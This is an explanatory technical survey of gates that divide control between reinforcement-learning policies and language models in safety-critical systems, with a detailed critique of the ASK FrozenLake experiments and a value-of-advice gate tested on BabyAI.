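# Gating between a reinforcement-learning policy and a language model in safety-critical control

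## How a gate divides control between a learned policy and a language model

Some experimental controllers for traffic lights, insulin pumps, drones, cars and heat pumps contain two decision-makers. The base policy is a small, fast controller, usually trained by reinforcement learning. The language model is a large model that processes and generates text (a vision-language model also processes images). It is far slower than the base policy but has general knowledge from its training text. A gate is a rule or network that decides at each step whether to consult the language model and whether to execute the action it recommends. The designers hope that the policy will handle ordinary operation and that the language model will help in situations the policy was not prepared for.

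Nearly all the evidence on whether gating works comes from simulators, and from models such as GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B that are well behind those of late 2026. A failure by one of them shows only that the model failed in that set-up, and a newer model might do better.

### The control loop and the learned policy

A controller repeats a short cycle. Sensors measure the system, the controller picks an action, and actuators carry it out. In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues simulate a patient whose glucose sensor reports every 3 minutes. After each report, the controller sets an infusion rate and the pump delivers it, 480 times a day. The traffic lights in *iLLM-TSC*, by Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), run on a cycle of 5 seconds. The length of the cycle determines how long a language model can take before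 its answer is out of date.

The policy is a function from the measured state to an action. Reinforcement learning finds the policy by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*). Most policies in this literature come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

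Such a policy can perform excellently in the situations it trained on and still fail badly in others. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used simulated diabetes patients to test eight algorithms that train policies under explicit safety limits. Policies that respected the limits on the training patients frequently broke them on out-of-distribution patients, meaning patients unlike those in training. The new patients' bodies responded differently to insulin in ways the policies could not observe.

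The reward can also leave something out. Pang and Wang's policy was trained to minimise average waiting time. In one of their cases, an ambulance approaches the junction and the policy gives green to the lanes with more vehicles, which is correct under that reward. The policy's inputs can be wrong or incomplete too. Pang and Wang simulated a poor radio link that replaced a reading with zero one time in five, so that a full lane could look empty. In *VLMLight*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), the policy receives vehicle flow, lane occupancy and signal status for each traffic movement but not vehicle type, so more training would not help it recognise a fire engine.

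A language model might do better because the rule that traffic gives way to an ambulance appears in a great many texts. Cao and colleagues list broad world knowledge and transfer to unfamiliar tasks among the main attractions of these models for reinforcement learning. But the prompt in *iLLM-TSC* states that emergency vehicles have priority, so there the designers supplied the rule themselves. If designers can name the missing event, they can often add it to the sensors and the reward and retrain the policy. The argument for a language model is stronger for events that nobody thought to list, which are also the hardest to include in a test.

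General knowledge also doesn't guarantee skill at control. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters steered alone across small grid maps and almost never reached the goal on the test maps. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), by contrast, models tuned for reasoning consistently reached their goals with only a partial view of the map, though by longer routes than necessary. Even so, the paper recommends keeping language-model calls for infrequent, abstract decisions and leaving fast control to conventional algorithms.

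### Whether to consult, and whether to execute

A gate decides whether to call the language model and then whether to accept the action it proposes, and these decisions require different information. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) separates them explicitly. The gate can only estimate the likely value of an answer before the call, but afterward it can check whether the proposed action is good enough.

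The trigger is the condition under which the gate consults the language model. A common choice is high uncertainty in the policy, which ASK estimates from the spread of repeated predictions. Shihab and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to the value of advice. Advice changes nothing in a wholly new state if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but it may matter in a familiar state where a small error in the estimates would change the choice. They use a different test for execution, in which the advised action passes only if a pessimistic estimate of its value is within a small tolerance of the most optimistic estimate for any action. Advice can therefore be useful even when the gate does not execute the advised action.

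Many existing systems have no such second test. In ASK, once uncertainty crosses the threshold, the software executes any language model action it can parse. Protection then depends entirely on the trigger and on the model being right.

### Four arrangements

ASK is the simplest example of a gate that switches control on a trigger. The policy acts alone until its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. The gate then sends the language model a description of the surroundings and the policy's chosen action, labelled as an autopilot suggestion, and executes the reply. If the reply is malformed, the gate executes the policy's action instead. VLMLight switches based on the content of the scene. A vision-language model describes each camera view, and a language model reads the descriptions and hands the decision either to the policy or to a slower chain of three language-model agents. This design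 consults a language model at every decision, including routine ones, so handing a decision to the policy avoids only the slower chain.

The *iLLM-TSC* controller has GPT-4 review every action instead of relying on a trigger. The policy proposes a signal phase. GPT-4 receives the proposal together with the queues and the position of any emergency vehicle, judges whether the proposal is reasonable, and returns a final phase. After three unreadable replies, the controller uses the policy's proposal. This design avoids the risk that a trigger misses a danger, but it requires a GPT-4 call at every step, and any call could replace a good decision with a worse one.

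Blending mixes the two actions, which is possible when actions are quantities such as a dose. Lops and colleagues use a three-part rule, where the spread is the standard deviation of the policy's distribution over doses:

| Condition | Insulin rate before safety limits |
|---|---|
| Spread at most 0.01, and the two rates differ by less than 0.01 units a minute | The policy's rate |
| Spread at least 0.05 | 40% policy, 60% language model |
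| Anything else | The plain average of the two |

Under this rule, even a policy with a very narrow spread gets only half the weight whenever the language model disagrees with it by at least 0.01 units a minute. Blending can also combine two safe actions into an unsafe one. For example, if one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other would steer right, averaging their actions causes a collision.

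A language model can also choose among several policies. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues run four trained policies side by side. Every 5 minutes, each policy proposes an action, and the language model either picks one policy or gives weights to two of them. If its output is still invalid after a retry, the PPO policy controls that step. The language model cannot go outside the range of the proposals, which limits both the damage it can do and the benefit it can bring. If all the policies share a reward that omits some event, there may be no good proposal to choose.

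### What an override is worth

An override occurs when the system executes the language model's action instead of a different action chosen by the policy. The same simple calculation shows when overrides are beneficial in all four arrangements.

Let *f* be the intervention rate, the share of control steps at which the gate consults the language model. Let *o* be the overwrite rate, the share of consultations in which the language model's action differs from the policy's. If the gate executes every differing answer, overrides occur on a share *f·o* of all steps. (A gate that rejects some answers reduces that share; with blending, any consultation that shifts the action counts.) Of these overrides a share *h* helps, with an average benefit *B*, and a share *m* harms, with an average loss *L*. The rest make no difference. So

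$$\text{expected gain per step} = f \cdot o \cdot (hB - mL) - \text{cost of delay}.$$

Set the delay aside for a moment. Since *f* and *o* are positive whenever overrides happen at all, the sign of the gain depends only on the bracket. Overrides pay if *hB* > *mL*, and dividing both sides by *mB* gives the break-even condition:

$$\frac{h}{m} > \frac{L}{B}.$$

If a bad override does ten times as much harm as a good one prevents, the language model needs more than ten good overrides for every bad one, so it must be right in more than about 91% of the overrides that matter. A model that is right more often than the policy on average can still fall short of this. If the bracket is negative, consulting the model more often increases the loss, because *f* multiplies the bracket.

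The results in ASK allow a rough estimate of the average effect of an override. On 8×8 maps, the policy reached the goal in 79 of 100 episodes alone and in 71 with a 3-billion-parameter language model attached. The gate consulted the model on 14.7% of steps, and the model's action differed from the policy's in 6.6% of consultations, so overrides occurred on about 1% of steps. Episodes averaged 18 steps, which gives about 0.18 overrides and 0.08 lost successes per episode, or a little under half a success lost per override. This estimate is crude because averages taken over episodes do not multiply exactly, and chance alone could produce a gap of eight episodes in a hundred. It also gives only the net value of the bracket, because *f* and *o* do not separate helpful overrides from harmful ones. A paper that reported *h* and *m* would be much more useful.

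Unlike the other terms in the formula, delay affects the controller at every consultation, including those in which the language model agrees with the policy. On the same maps, the gate consulted a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 59% of steps, and the model's action differed from the policy's in 0.13% of those consultations, or about one override in 1,300 steps. The success rate was exactly the same as the policy's alone, so the consultations had no benefit. A delay of a few seconds is trivial for a heat pump but may be catastrophic for a drone, unless the controller plans around the wait.

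### Rare dangers and false alarms

The shares *h* and *m* depend on both the language model and which steps the trigger selects. When dangers are rare, even an accurate trigger selects mostly safe steps.

Suppose danger is present at 1 step in 10,000, and a trigger fires on 95% of dangerous steps and 1% of safe ones. In a million steps, it fires on 95 of the 100 dangerous steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe steps, so only about 1 in 106 of its 10,094 alarms is correct. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 safe steps to about 1 in 10,500.

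Even if the language model responds perfectly to all 95 real dangers, the gate can do more harm than good. In the 9,999 false alarms, the policy's action was already fine, so the model can at best agree or make a harmless change. If it makes a harmful change in just 1% of them, there will be about 100 harmful overrides and 95 helpful ones, which is a net harm if the stakes are equal.

The harm from an unnecessary override seldom equals the benefit of a necessary one. When an unnecessary override delays some drivers by a few seconds at a red light and a necessary one lets an ambulance through, *L/B* is tiny and the gate can tolerate many false alarms. An insulin controller can tolerate far fewer, because an unneeded dose can itself cause an emergency. The same trigger and model could therefore be useful at a junction but dangerous in an insulin pump.

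Rarity also makes testing hard. If a controller fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. This has the same form as the exponential reliability function in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on those of the computer scientist Lui Sha. The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when *pn* is about 3, so zero failures in *n* trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

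A hundred episodes without a failure are thus still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Lops and colleagues ran 20 simulated days for each of ten virtual adults. Some of those 200 days included a dangerous low, but even if none had, the rule would still have allowed one on up to 1.5% of days, or five or six a year for each patient. Even that limit is too optimistic, because days from the same patient are not fully independent. Steps within one episode are less independent still, so counting steps instead of episodes makes a test look much stronger than it is. For a gate meant to handle ambulances, the relevant *n* is the number of ambulances, and handling twenty without a mistake bounds the failure rate at about 15%.

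*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives commercial aviation's standard for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

### Simplex and its reversal

Since nobody can test for that long, engineers have looked for a part of the system that is simple enough to verify. The Simplex architecture is the classic approach. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral adviser was Sha, traces it to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the idea to controllers built on deep learning. A high-performance controller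 with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor determines when to switch.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the example of a ground rover whose safe controller only brakes, as hard as it can. From speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. The safe controller can then guarantee that there will be no collision only if the monitor hands it control while the nearest obstacle is more than 2 metres away, even if nothing looks wrong yet.

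Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one member of a wider family, run time assurance, in which the unverified controller may even be a person. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Designers of such systems must also decide when to hand control back. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a stated release condition holds, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which risks chattering, or rapid switching between the two. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), a forerunner of the blending arrangement, makes the handover less abrupt by blending the two controllers, with a full switch as the special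 case where one has weight 1 and the other 0.

A safety filter checks each proposed action against explicit constraints and blocks or changes any action that violates them. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define a safety filter by three parts: a monitor that judges the action, a fallback policy that supplies a safer one, and a rule for intervening. They argue that the fallback is essential because blocking an action is not always safe. For example, a car approaching an obstacle at speed will hit it if the car receives no steering command.

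In reinforcement learning, such a filter is usually called a shield, and Kwon and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and others for the idea. Kwon and colleagues' own shield forecasts a patient's glucose under each of the policy's most likely actions and lowers the probability of those that lead out of the safe range. It increased time in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14% for the stronger policies, on patients outside the training set and without retraining.

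Handing control to a language model reverses the arrangement in Simplex, where the guarantee comes entirely from the simple, verified component that takes over. In a language-model gate, the component that takes over is larger, slower and less verified than the one it replaces. The trigger may be good evidence that the policy is in trouble, but it is no evidence that the language model can handle the situation. The last resort is also weaker than in Simplex. When the language model returns nonsense, ASK, *iLLM-TSC* and the heat-pump controller all fall back on a learned policy, which in ASK is the same policy whose uncertainty triggered the call.

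A language model may well still choose better than a policy in an unfamiliar situation, but switching to it doesn't guarantee safety. Any guarantee has to come from another component. Lops and colleagues apply fixed limits after the blend, which stop insulin when glucose is below 90 milligrams per decilitre and restrict how fast the dose can change, regardless of which component produced the dose.

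## Handing over when the policy is uncertain: the ASK experiments on FrozenLake

Unlike the insulin controller, Adaptive Safety through Knowledge (ASK), which Monteiro and colleagues published in April 2026, has no fixed limits after the language model. The test bed is FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice tiles one step at a time. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and falling into a hole ends the episode with 0, so the average reward is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal. Monteiro and colleagues switched off the random slipping that the game can include. The grid does not change while the language model runs, so delay does not affect the result.

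### How the gate measures uncertainty

At each step the policy, a PPO network, proposes one of four moves. ASK then runs the same observation through the network 100 times with dropout, which switches off a different random set of the network's units on each pass. Dropout is normally used in training, but ASK leaves it on afterwards because the passes give slightly different probabilities for the moves, and these differences indicate how sure the network is.

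If the total uncertainty reaches the threshold, the language model receives the policy's suggested move, the positions of the agent and the goal, the four neighbouring tiles, and the tiles two steps away in each direction. It must return one move and no explanation. If the reply is invalid, the agent takes the policy's move.

The total has two parts. Let *p*ₜ(*a*) be the probability that pass *t* gives to action *a*, let *p̄* be the average over all *T* passes, and let *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) be the entropy of a distribution, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. In the standard form, set out by Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, the parts are

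$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t), \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{a} p_t(a)\,\log\frac{p_t(a)}{\bar p(a)}.$$

The aleatoric part is how undecided the passes are on average, taken one at a time. The epistemic part is how far they disagree with their own average. To add them, split the logarithm in the second formula into log *p*ₜ(*a*) − log *p̄*(*a*). The first piece averages to minus the aleatoric part and cancels it. What remains is

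$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} + U_{\text{epistemic}} = -\sum_a \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(a)\Big)\log \bar p(a) = H(\bar p),$$

the entropy of the averaged action distribution.

Suppose there are two actions, and two passes through the network give them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693. Each pass alone has entropy 0.325, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic because the passes disagree. If both passes instead give (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 0.693, but all of it is aleatoric because the passes agree and favor neither action. ASK treats the two cases identically because its gate uses only the total.

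Aleatoric uncertainty usually means randomness in the world that no amount of data would remove, but this version of FrozenLake has no randomness. The aleatoric part instead reflects how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, and an even spread is often harmless. Where moving right and moving down both lead safely to the goal, a good policy may split its probability evenly between them, which gives an entropy of 0.693. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, in general, a uniform distribution can mean either complete ignorance or perfect knowledge that the outcomes are equally likely. A gate that triggers on entropy will consult the language model in both cases.

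### Maps of the training size

Monteiro and colleagues trained policies on 6×6, 7×7 and 8×8 maps and paired them with seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. All the policies reached the goal every time in training. The researchers then used one set of new maps to choose the threshold and another to test the result, with 100 episodes for each combination.

An automatic search chose a threshold for each model and map size, using ten trials between 0.10 and 1.20. With four actions, total uncertainty can be at most log 4, or 1.386. A policy that gives its most likely move 88% probability and splits the rest evenly has a total uncertainty of about 0.48, which was the 72B model's average threshold. If the most likely move gets 62%, the total is about 1.08, the 14B model's average threshold.

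On the test maps, no language model improved the success rate by more than one percentage point. The 3B model lowered it the most, from 0.79 to 0.71 on 8×8 maps. On the same maps, four of the other models changed few or none of the policy's actions and left its success rate unchanged, while the 7B model matched that rate but took longer routes.

Tuning the threshold did not protect against bad advice either. On the 8×8 maps used to choose the threshold, the policy scored 0.48 with the 3B model and 0.75 alone, so it would have done better never handing over to the model. No threshold in the search range was certain to prevent every handover.

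The paper treats the thresholds as evidence about the language models. For instance, it says the 1.5B model's low average threshold of 0.54 suggests "well-calibrated" uncertainty. But the uncertainty comes from the policy, not the language model. The 1.5B model also never changed an action on these maps, so every threshold gives the same reward and the search might as well have picked one at random. The same applies to the 32B model.

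The paper's text describes overwrite rates as shares of consultations, but the tables appear to report them as shares of all steps. No overwrite rate exceeds the corresponding intervention rate, and in one run of the 0.5B model both are 61.68%. Overrides reduced success under either definition. But if the rates are shares of steps, the 3B model overrode the policy about 1.2 times per 8×8 episode instead of 0.18, and each override led to about 0.07 fewer successes on average instead of nearly 0.5.

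On 8×8 maps, the policy failed in 21 of 100 episodes. ASK consulted the 32B model on 43% of steps, but the score did not change. All 21 failures must have ended in a hole, because episode lengths varied too little (a standard deviation of about 3 steps) for any run to have wandered until time ran out. A prompt just before each fall would have listed the hole as a neighbouring tile. So at each of the 21 fatal moves, either the gate did not fire, or it fired and the model returned a move into a labelled hole.

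The first explanation seems more likely, because the same model steered well from the same kind of prompt in the transfer runs. But if the gate had fired as often on fatal moves as on others, the chance of it missing all 21 would have been less than 1 in 100,000, so the policy was probably more confident than usual when it moved into holes. The uncertainty values for those 21 moves would resolve the question, but the published results give only averages.

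### Moving an 8×8 policy to smaller maps

The second experiment took the policy trained on 8×8 maps and ran it on smaller ones. Alone, it almost never reached the goal. The larger language models changed that dramatically:

| Map | Policy alone | With 1.5B | With 7B | With 14B | With 32B | With 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
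| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

An improvement from 0 to 95 successes in 100 cannot be luck, but selective consultation cannot explain it either. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to the policy handling familiar situations and the language model handling uncertain ones. However, the intervention rate was 100% in every one of these test runs, for every model and map size, so the language model chose every move after seeing the policy's suggestion. A random gate with the same intervention rate would have behaved identically.

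The threshold is also hard to account for. On the 7×7 maps used for tuning, the gate never consulted the 32B model and the score was 0.00, but on the 7×7 test maps it consulted the model at every step and the score was 0.58. A single fixed threshold is unlikely to produce both results on maps of the same size, so the test runs may have used a different setting from the one reported for the tuning runs.

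The paper does not show whether the language model could have done as well without the policy on the 4×4 and 5×5 maps, where the gains were largest. It says that the combination succeeds where both parts fail alone, but its evidence that the language model fails alone is a baseline from the experiment on maps of the training size. The paper calls 6×6 the simplest grid in that experiment, so the baseline did not cover the smaller maps. The baseline also used a different prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, while ASK's prompt forbids any explanation.

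The baseline's results are also puzzling. The language models scored as high as 0.60 to 0.80 on the tuning maps and near zero on the test maps. They had trained on neither set, so the test maps should not have been harder for them. A difference in setup between the two runs would be a natural explanation. A fair test would run ASK's exact prompt on the transfer maps once with the policy's suggestion, once without it, and once with a random move in its place. The 32B and 72B models rejected the suggestion on about half of the steps, but we can't tell from this whether the suggestion helped on the other steps.

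A few lines of code could also apply the rules in ASK's prompt, using much less computation than a language model. The prompt identifies the unsafe neighbouring tiles and instructs the language model to replace an unsafe suggestion with a safe move and to prefer moves towards the goal. A program could discard moves into holes or off the map, keep the policy's suggestion if it remains, and otherwise take the remaining move that ends nearest the goal. This program would sometimes get stuck. If there were holes both below and to the right of the agent, it might repeatedly step away and back. The language model could get stuck in the same way, because ASK's prompt doesn't include past moves.

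The software builds the prompt from a complete description of the grid, from which a standard breadth-first search would find the shortest safe route on every map that has one. Monteiro and colleagues say that they did not set out to beat specialised planners, which is fair. But FrozenLake is still a poor test of what a language model might add, because the prompt already contains all the relevant knowledge. Retraining the policy is another alternative to using a language model. Policies trained on maps of the right size scored 0.93 on 6×6 and 0.86 on 7×7, compared with 0.75 and 0.68 for the 72B model with the transferred policy.

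### What model size changed

The paper describes a "capability threshold" at 32 billion parameters. The table does show a large jump in performance between 14B and 32B, but the 1.5B model beat the 3B, 7B and 14B models, so performance did not rise steadily with size. All seven models come from one family, released in 2024, and received the same prompt, so the pattern may be specific to that family and prompt.

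Reward is also zero whether the agent falls into a hole or runs out of steps, though the difference matters for safety. With the 7B model, every transfer episode lasted exactly 61 steps, evidently the limit for those runs. The agent never reached the goal, but it never fell into a hole either. The policy alone also scored zero on 4×4 maps, but its episode lengths (an average of 47 steps with a standard deviation of 49) only make sense if nearly half the episodes ran to a limit of 100 steps and most of the others ended in a hole almost immediately. So the 7B model removed the falls without raising the score. Whether that makes a controller safer depends on whether the system can stall without harm, as a warehouse robot usually can but a drone in flight can't for long.

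ASK measures the policy's uncertainty but never the language model's. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, applied dropout to the language model instead. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to advise an agent that was learning to fetch a key and unlock a door on a grid. Several passes through BERT gave an averaged distribution over actions, and its entropy *H* set the mixture:

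$$P = (1 - H)\,P_{\text{language model}} + H\,P_{\text{policy}}.$$

Advice therefore gets less weight as the adviser becomes less certain, whereas the insulin controller's blend and ASK's gate depend on the policy's uncertainty. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison point out that a language model can be highly confident and wrong, so low uncertainty does not make its answer reliable; the same is true of a policy.

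### Confident and wrong

ASK does not hand over to the language model when the passes agree on a move, even if that move is bad. The 100 passes are variations of a single network that learned from one set of maps and one reward. If that network learned a wrong rule or fails to represent something it needs, most of the variations will share the mistake, and averaging them will give a distribution with low entropy.

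Some networks become more confident as inputs become less familiar. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays within one region, where the gap between the top two scores keeps growing with distance. The network then exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities. With two options, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 88%, and a gap of 20 gives it all but two parts in a billion. The result shows that unfamiliar inputs don't always produce uncertain outputs, but it doesn't prove that confidence rises this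 way in FrozenLake, where the tiles of a small grid are not arbitrarily far from the training data.

Dropout had also failed at this before. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues trained agents in a grid world and in a continuous environment, then altered the environments and checked whether the agents' uncertainty rose. It did not rise reliably with dropout, but it did with an ensemble, in which several sets of outputs learn separately and uncertainty is measured by how much they differ. The ensemble's uncertainty also rose more when the environment had changed more. The comparison with ASK is indirect because these agents learned the values of actions, unlike a PPO policy. Monteiro and colleagues list ensembles as future work.

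In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent in CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through obstacles to a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in testing. The agent had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, so in testing it tended to jump over the coin and keep running right. The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert policy, trained on the test levels, whenever the agent's action distribution looked uncertain. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including entropy.

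Asking for help raised the score, but the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. Across 1,000 levels, asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures to decide when to ask, at the same overall rate. This was probably because random requests also came before the mistake.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two gates directly on the test levels. One took the raw image as input and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other took only the agent's internal features and requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). The agent apparently had no internal representation of the coin, which it had never needed because going right was enough to earn the reward in training.

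A policy cannot be uncertain about something it does not represent. If a traffic-signal policy does not receive vehicle types, running more dropout passes when an ambulance arrives would only confirm its usual choice. An entropy trigger is therefore weakest for dangers missing from the policy's inputs or reward, which are the main reason for attaching a language model.

ASK was not compared with asking at random. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested random asking against several uncertainty measures and a detector of unusual inputs in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and robot manipulation. Random asking, with its rate tuned in advance, often matched or beat the more elaborate triggers, and no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. The helpers were designed to be competent, so an unneeded request incurred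 a fee but seldom caused a bad move. Unneeded requests are more dangerous when the helper is a fallible language model. When Shihab and colleagues tried an ASK-style gate on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, it triggered a request in nearly every state and did worse than never asking.

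## Asking only when advice is worth its cost: the BabyAI experiments

Shihab and colleagues designed a gate that estimates how much the language model's answer would improve the policy's choice. It compares that gain with the cost of the call to decide whether to ask, instead of using uncertainty as the trigger.

Suppose long experience has shown that one of two moves is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, with a 55% chance that going forward is the better one. Going forward is then worth 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.51 on average. Following an adviser that picks the better move 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the advice is worth 0.05. In a completely new state, going forward could be worth anything from 0.3 to 0.9. If going forward beats the alternative under every plausible estimate, advice is worth nothing, even though the uncertainty is much greater.

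The adviser's skill matters too. If it picks the better move only 40% of the time, following it in the familiar state is worth 0.48, which is less than the policy gets alone. High uncertainty can therefore be a reason not to ask. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in language-model agents that could use extra computation to compare possible moves. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the extra computation tended to help less when the agent's output had higher entropy with the model Phi-3.5 (correlation −0.16), but more with Llama-3.1 (+0.43).

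Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to two sources of uncertainty. An agent may have several good options, in which case more computation can help it compare them, or it may lack the information it needs, in which case more computation only builds on guesses. Where the signals were strong, reversing the direction of the gate cut success rates by 23 to 37 percentage points. Their agents used more computation on the same model instead of consulting a separate adviser, so the results are only indirect evidence about a policy with a language model attached.

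### Earlier work on when to ask

Before language models, researchers studied this problem as action advising, in which a trained teacher suggests moves to a learner. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) limited a teacher to 1,000 suggestions for a student learning Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The teacher could give them all at the start, or save them for states where it estimated a large gap between the best and worst moves. It did best when it advised only in those states and only when the student was about to make a mistake.

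Torrey and Taylor credit Clouse's 1996 thesis with a student that asks for advice whenever its confidence is low. Later versions for deep reinforcement learning asked when novelty or uncertainty was high. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) point out that novelty and uncertainty both fall as the student settles on a policy, even a bad one, so a student that learned badly on its own would not ask a teacher who arrived later. They therefore measured novelty only against states in which the student had already received advice. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used uncertainty to choose between asking, reusing earlier advice and acting alone, but mentioned the value of information as a possible replacement for uncertainty.

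In *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained the gate itself by reinforcement learning. In their system, When2Ask, a Vicuna language model chose skills such as "pick up the yellow key", and hand-written code carried them out. The gate, a small network, decided at each step whether to ask the language model for a new plan. It received the task reward, minus a penalty each time it asked and the plan came back unchanged.

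The 2024 conference version of When2Ask reports that, in simple rooms with a locked door, its agent always succeeded with about 4 calls to the language model per episode, against 26 for asking at every step. When the key had to match the colour of the door, the agent succeeded 83% of the time with 3.3 calls, while asking at every step succeeded only 49% of the time with 62 calls. But asking at random on half the steps succeeded 81% of the time with 24 calls, so much of the improvement over constant asking may have come from asking less often. A random gate limited to 3.3 calls would have shown whether the timing of the calls also mattered.

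### How the controller prices a call

The base policy in the BabyAI experiments is a network still in training. It estimates the return from each action with an ensemble, whose spread gives a low estimate *L* and a high estimate *U* around the average. A second model predicts what the language model would answer, using its past answers. For each possible answer *y*, including an unreadable one, the controller works out the action *d*(*y*) that it would actually take after receiving that answer. The estimated gain from asking is

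$$\widehat{\Delta} = \sum_y \hat p(y)\,\hat Q\big(s, d(y)\big) - \hat Q(s, a_0),$$

where *p̂*(*y*) is the predicted probability of the answer, *Q̂* is the average estimated return and *a*₀ is the action without a call. Usually *a*₀ is the base policy's proposal, but it can be a stored earlier answer. The controller consults the language model if calls remain in the budget and

$$\widehat{\Delta} - \beta \ge c,$$

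where *β* is a margin for error in the estimate and *c* is the price of a call, in units of return.

Once the answer arrives, the controller executes the advised action *a* only if

$$L(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} U(s,a') - \varepsilon,$$

where *ε* is a tolerance. The action's average estimate must also be at least as high as that of the base policy's proposal. Otherwise the controller executes the proposal.

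As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the estimates are as follows and the tolerance is 0.25.

| Move | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Left | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Right | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The highest upper estimate is 0.68, so an advised move needs a low estimate of at least 0.43, which forward and left both have. Suppose the base policy proposes right while exploring. The predicted answers are forward (50%), left (20%), right (20%) and something unreadable (10%). Forward would add 0.30 and left 0.25, while the other answers would leave the proposal in place. The estimated gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.20. This exceeds the margin of 0.02 plus the penalty for asking of 0.05, so the controller asks, and it goes left if the answer is left.

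If the controller cannot read the language model's answer, it goes right, even though the test would reject that action if the language model had advised it. The test applies only to the language model's actions, so it does not make the whole controller safe.

If the base policy proposes forward instead, the estimated gain is zero. Left passes the tolerance test but has a lower average than forward, so no answer would change the action. The same holds whenever the base policy proposes the action it rates highest. In these cases, asking is useful only if the stored answer is reused later, however close the estimates are.

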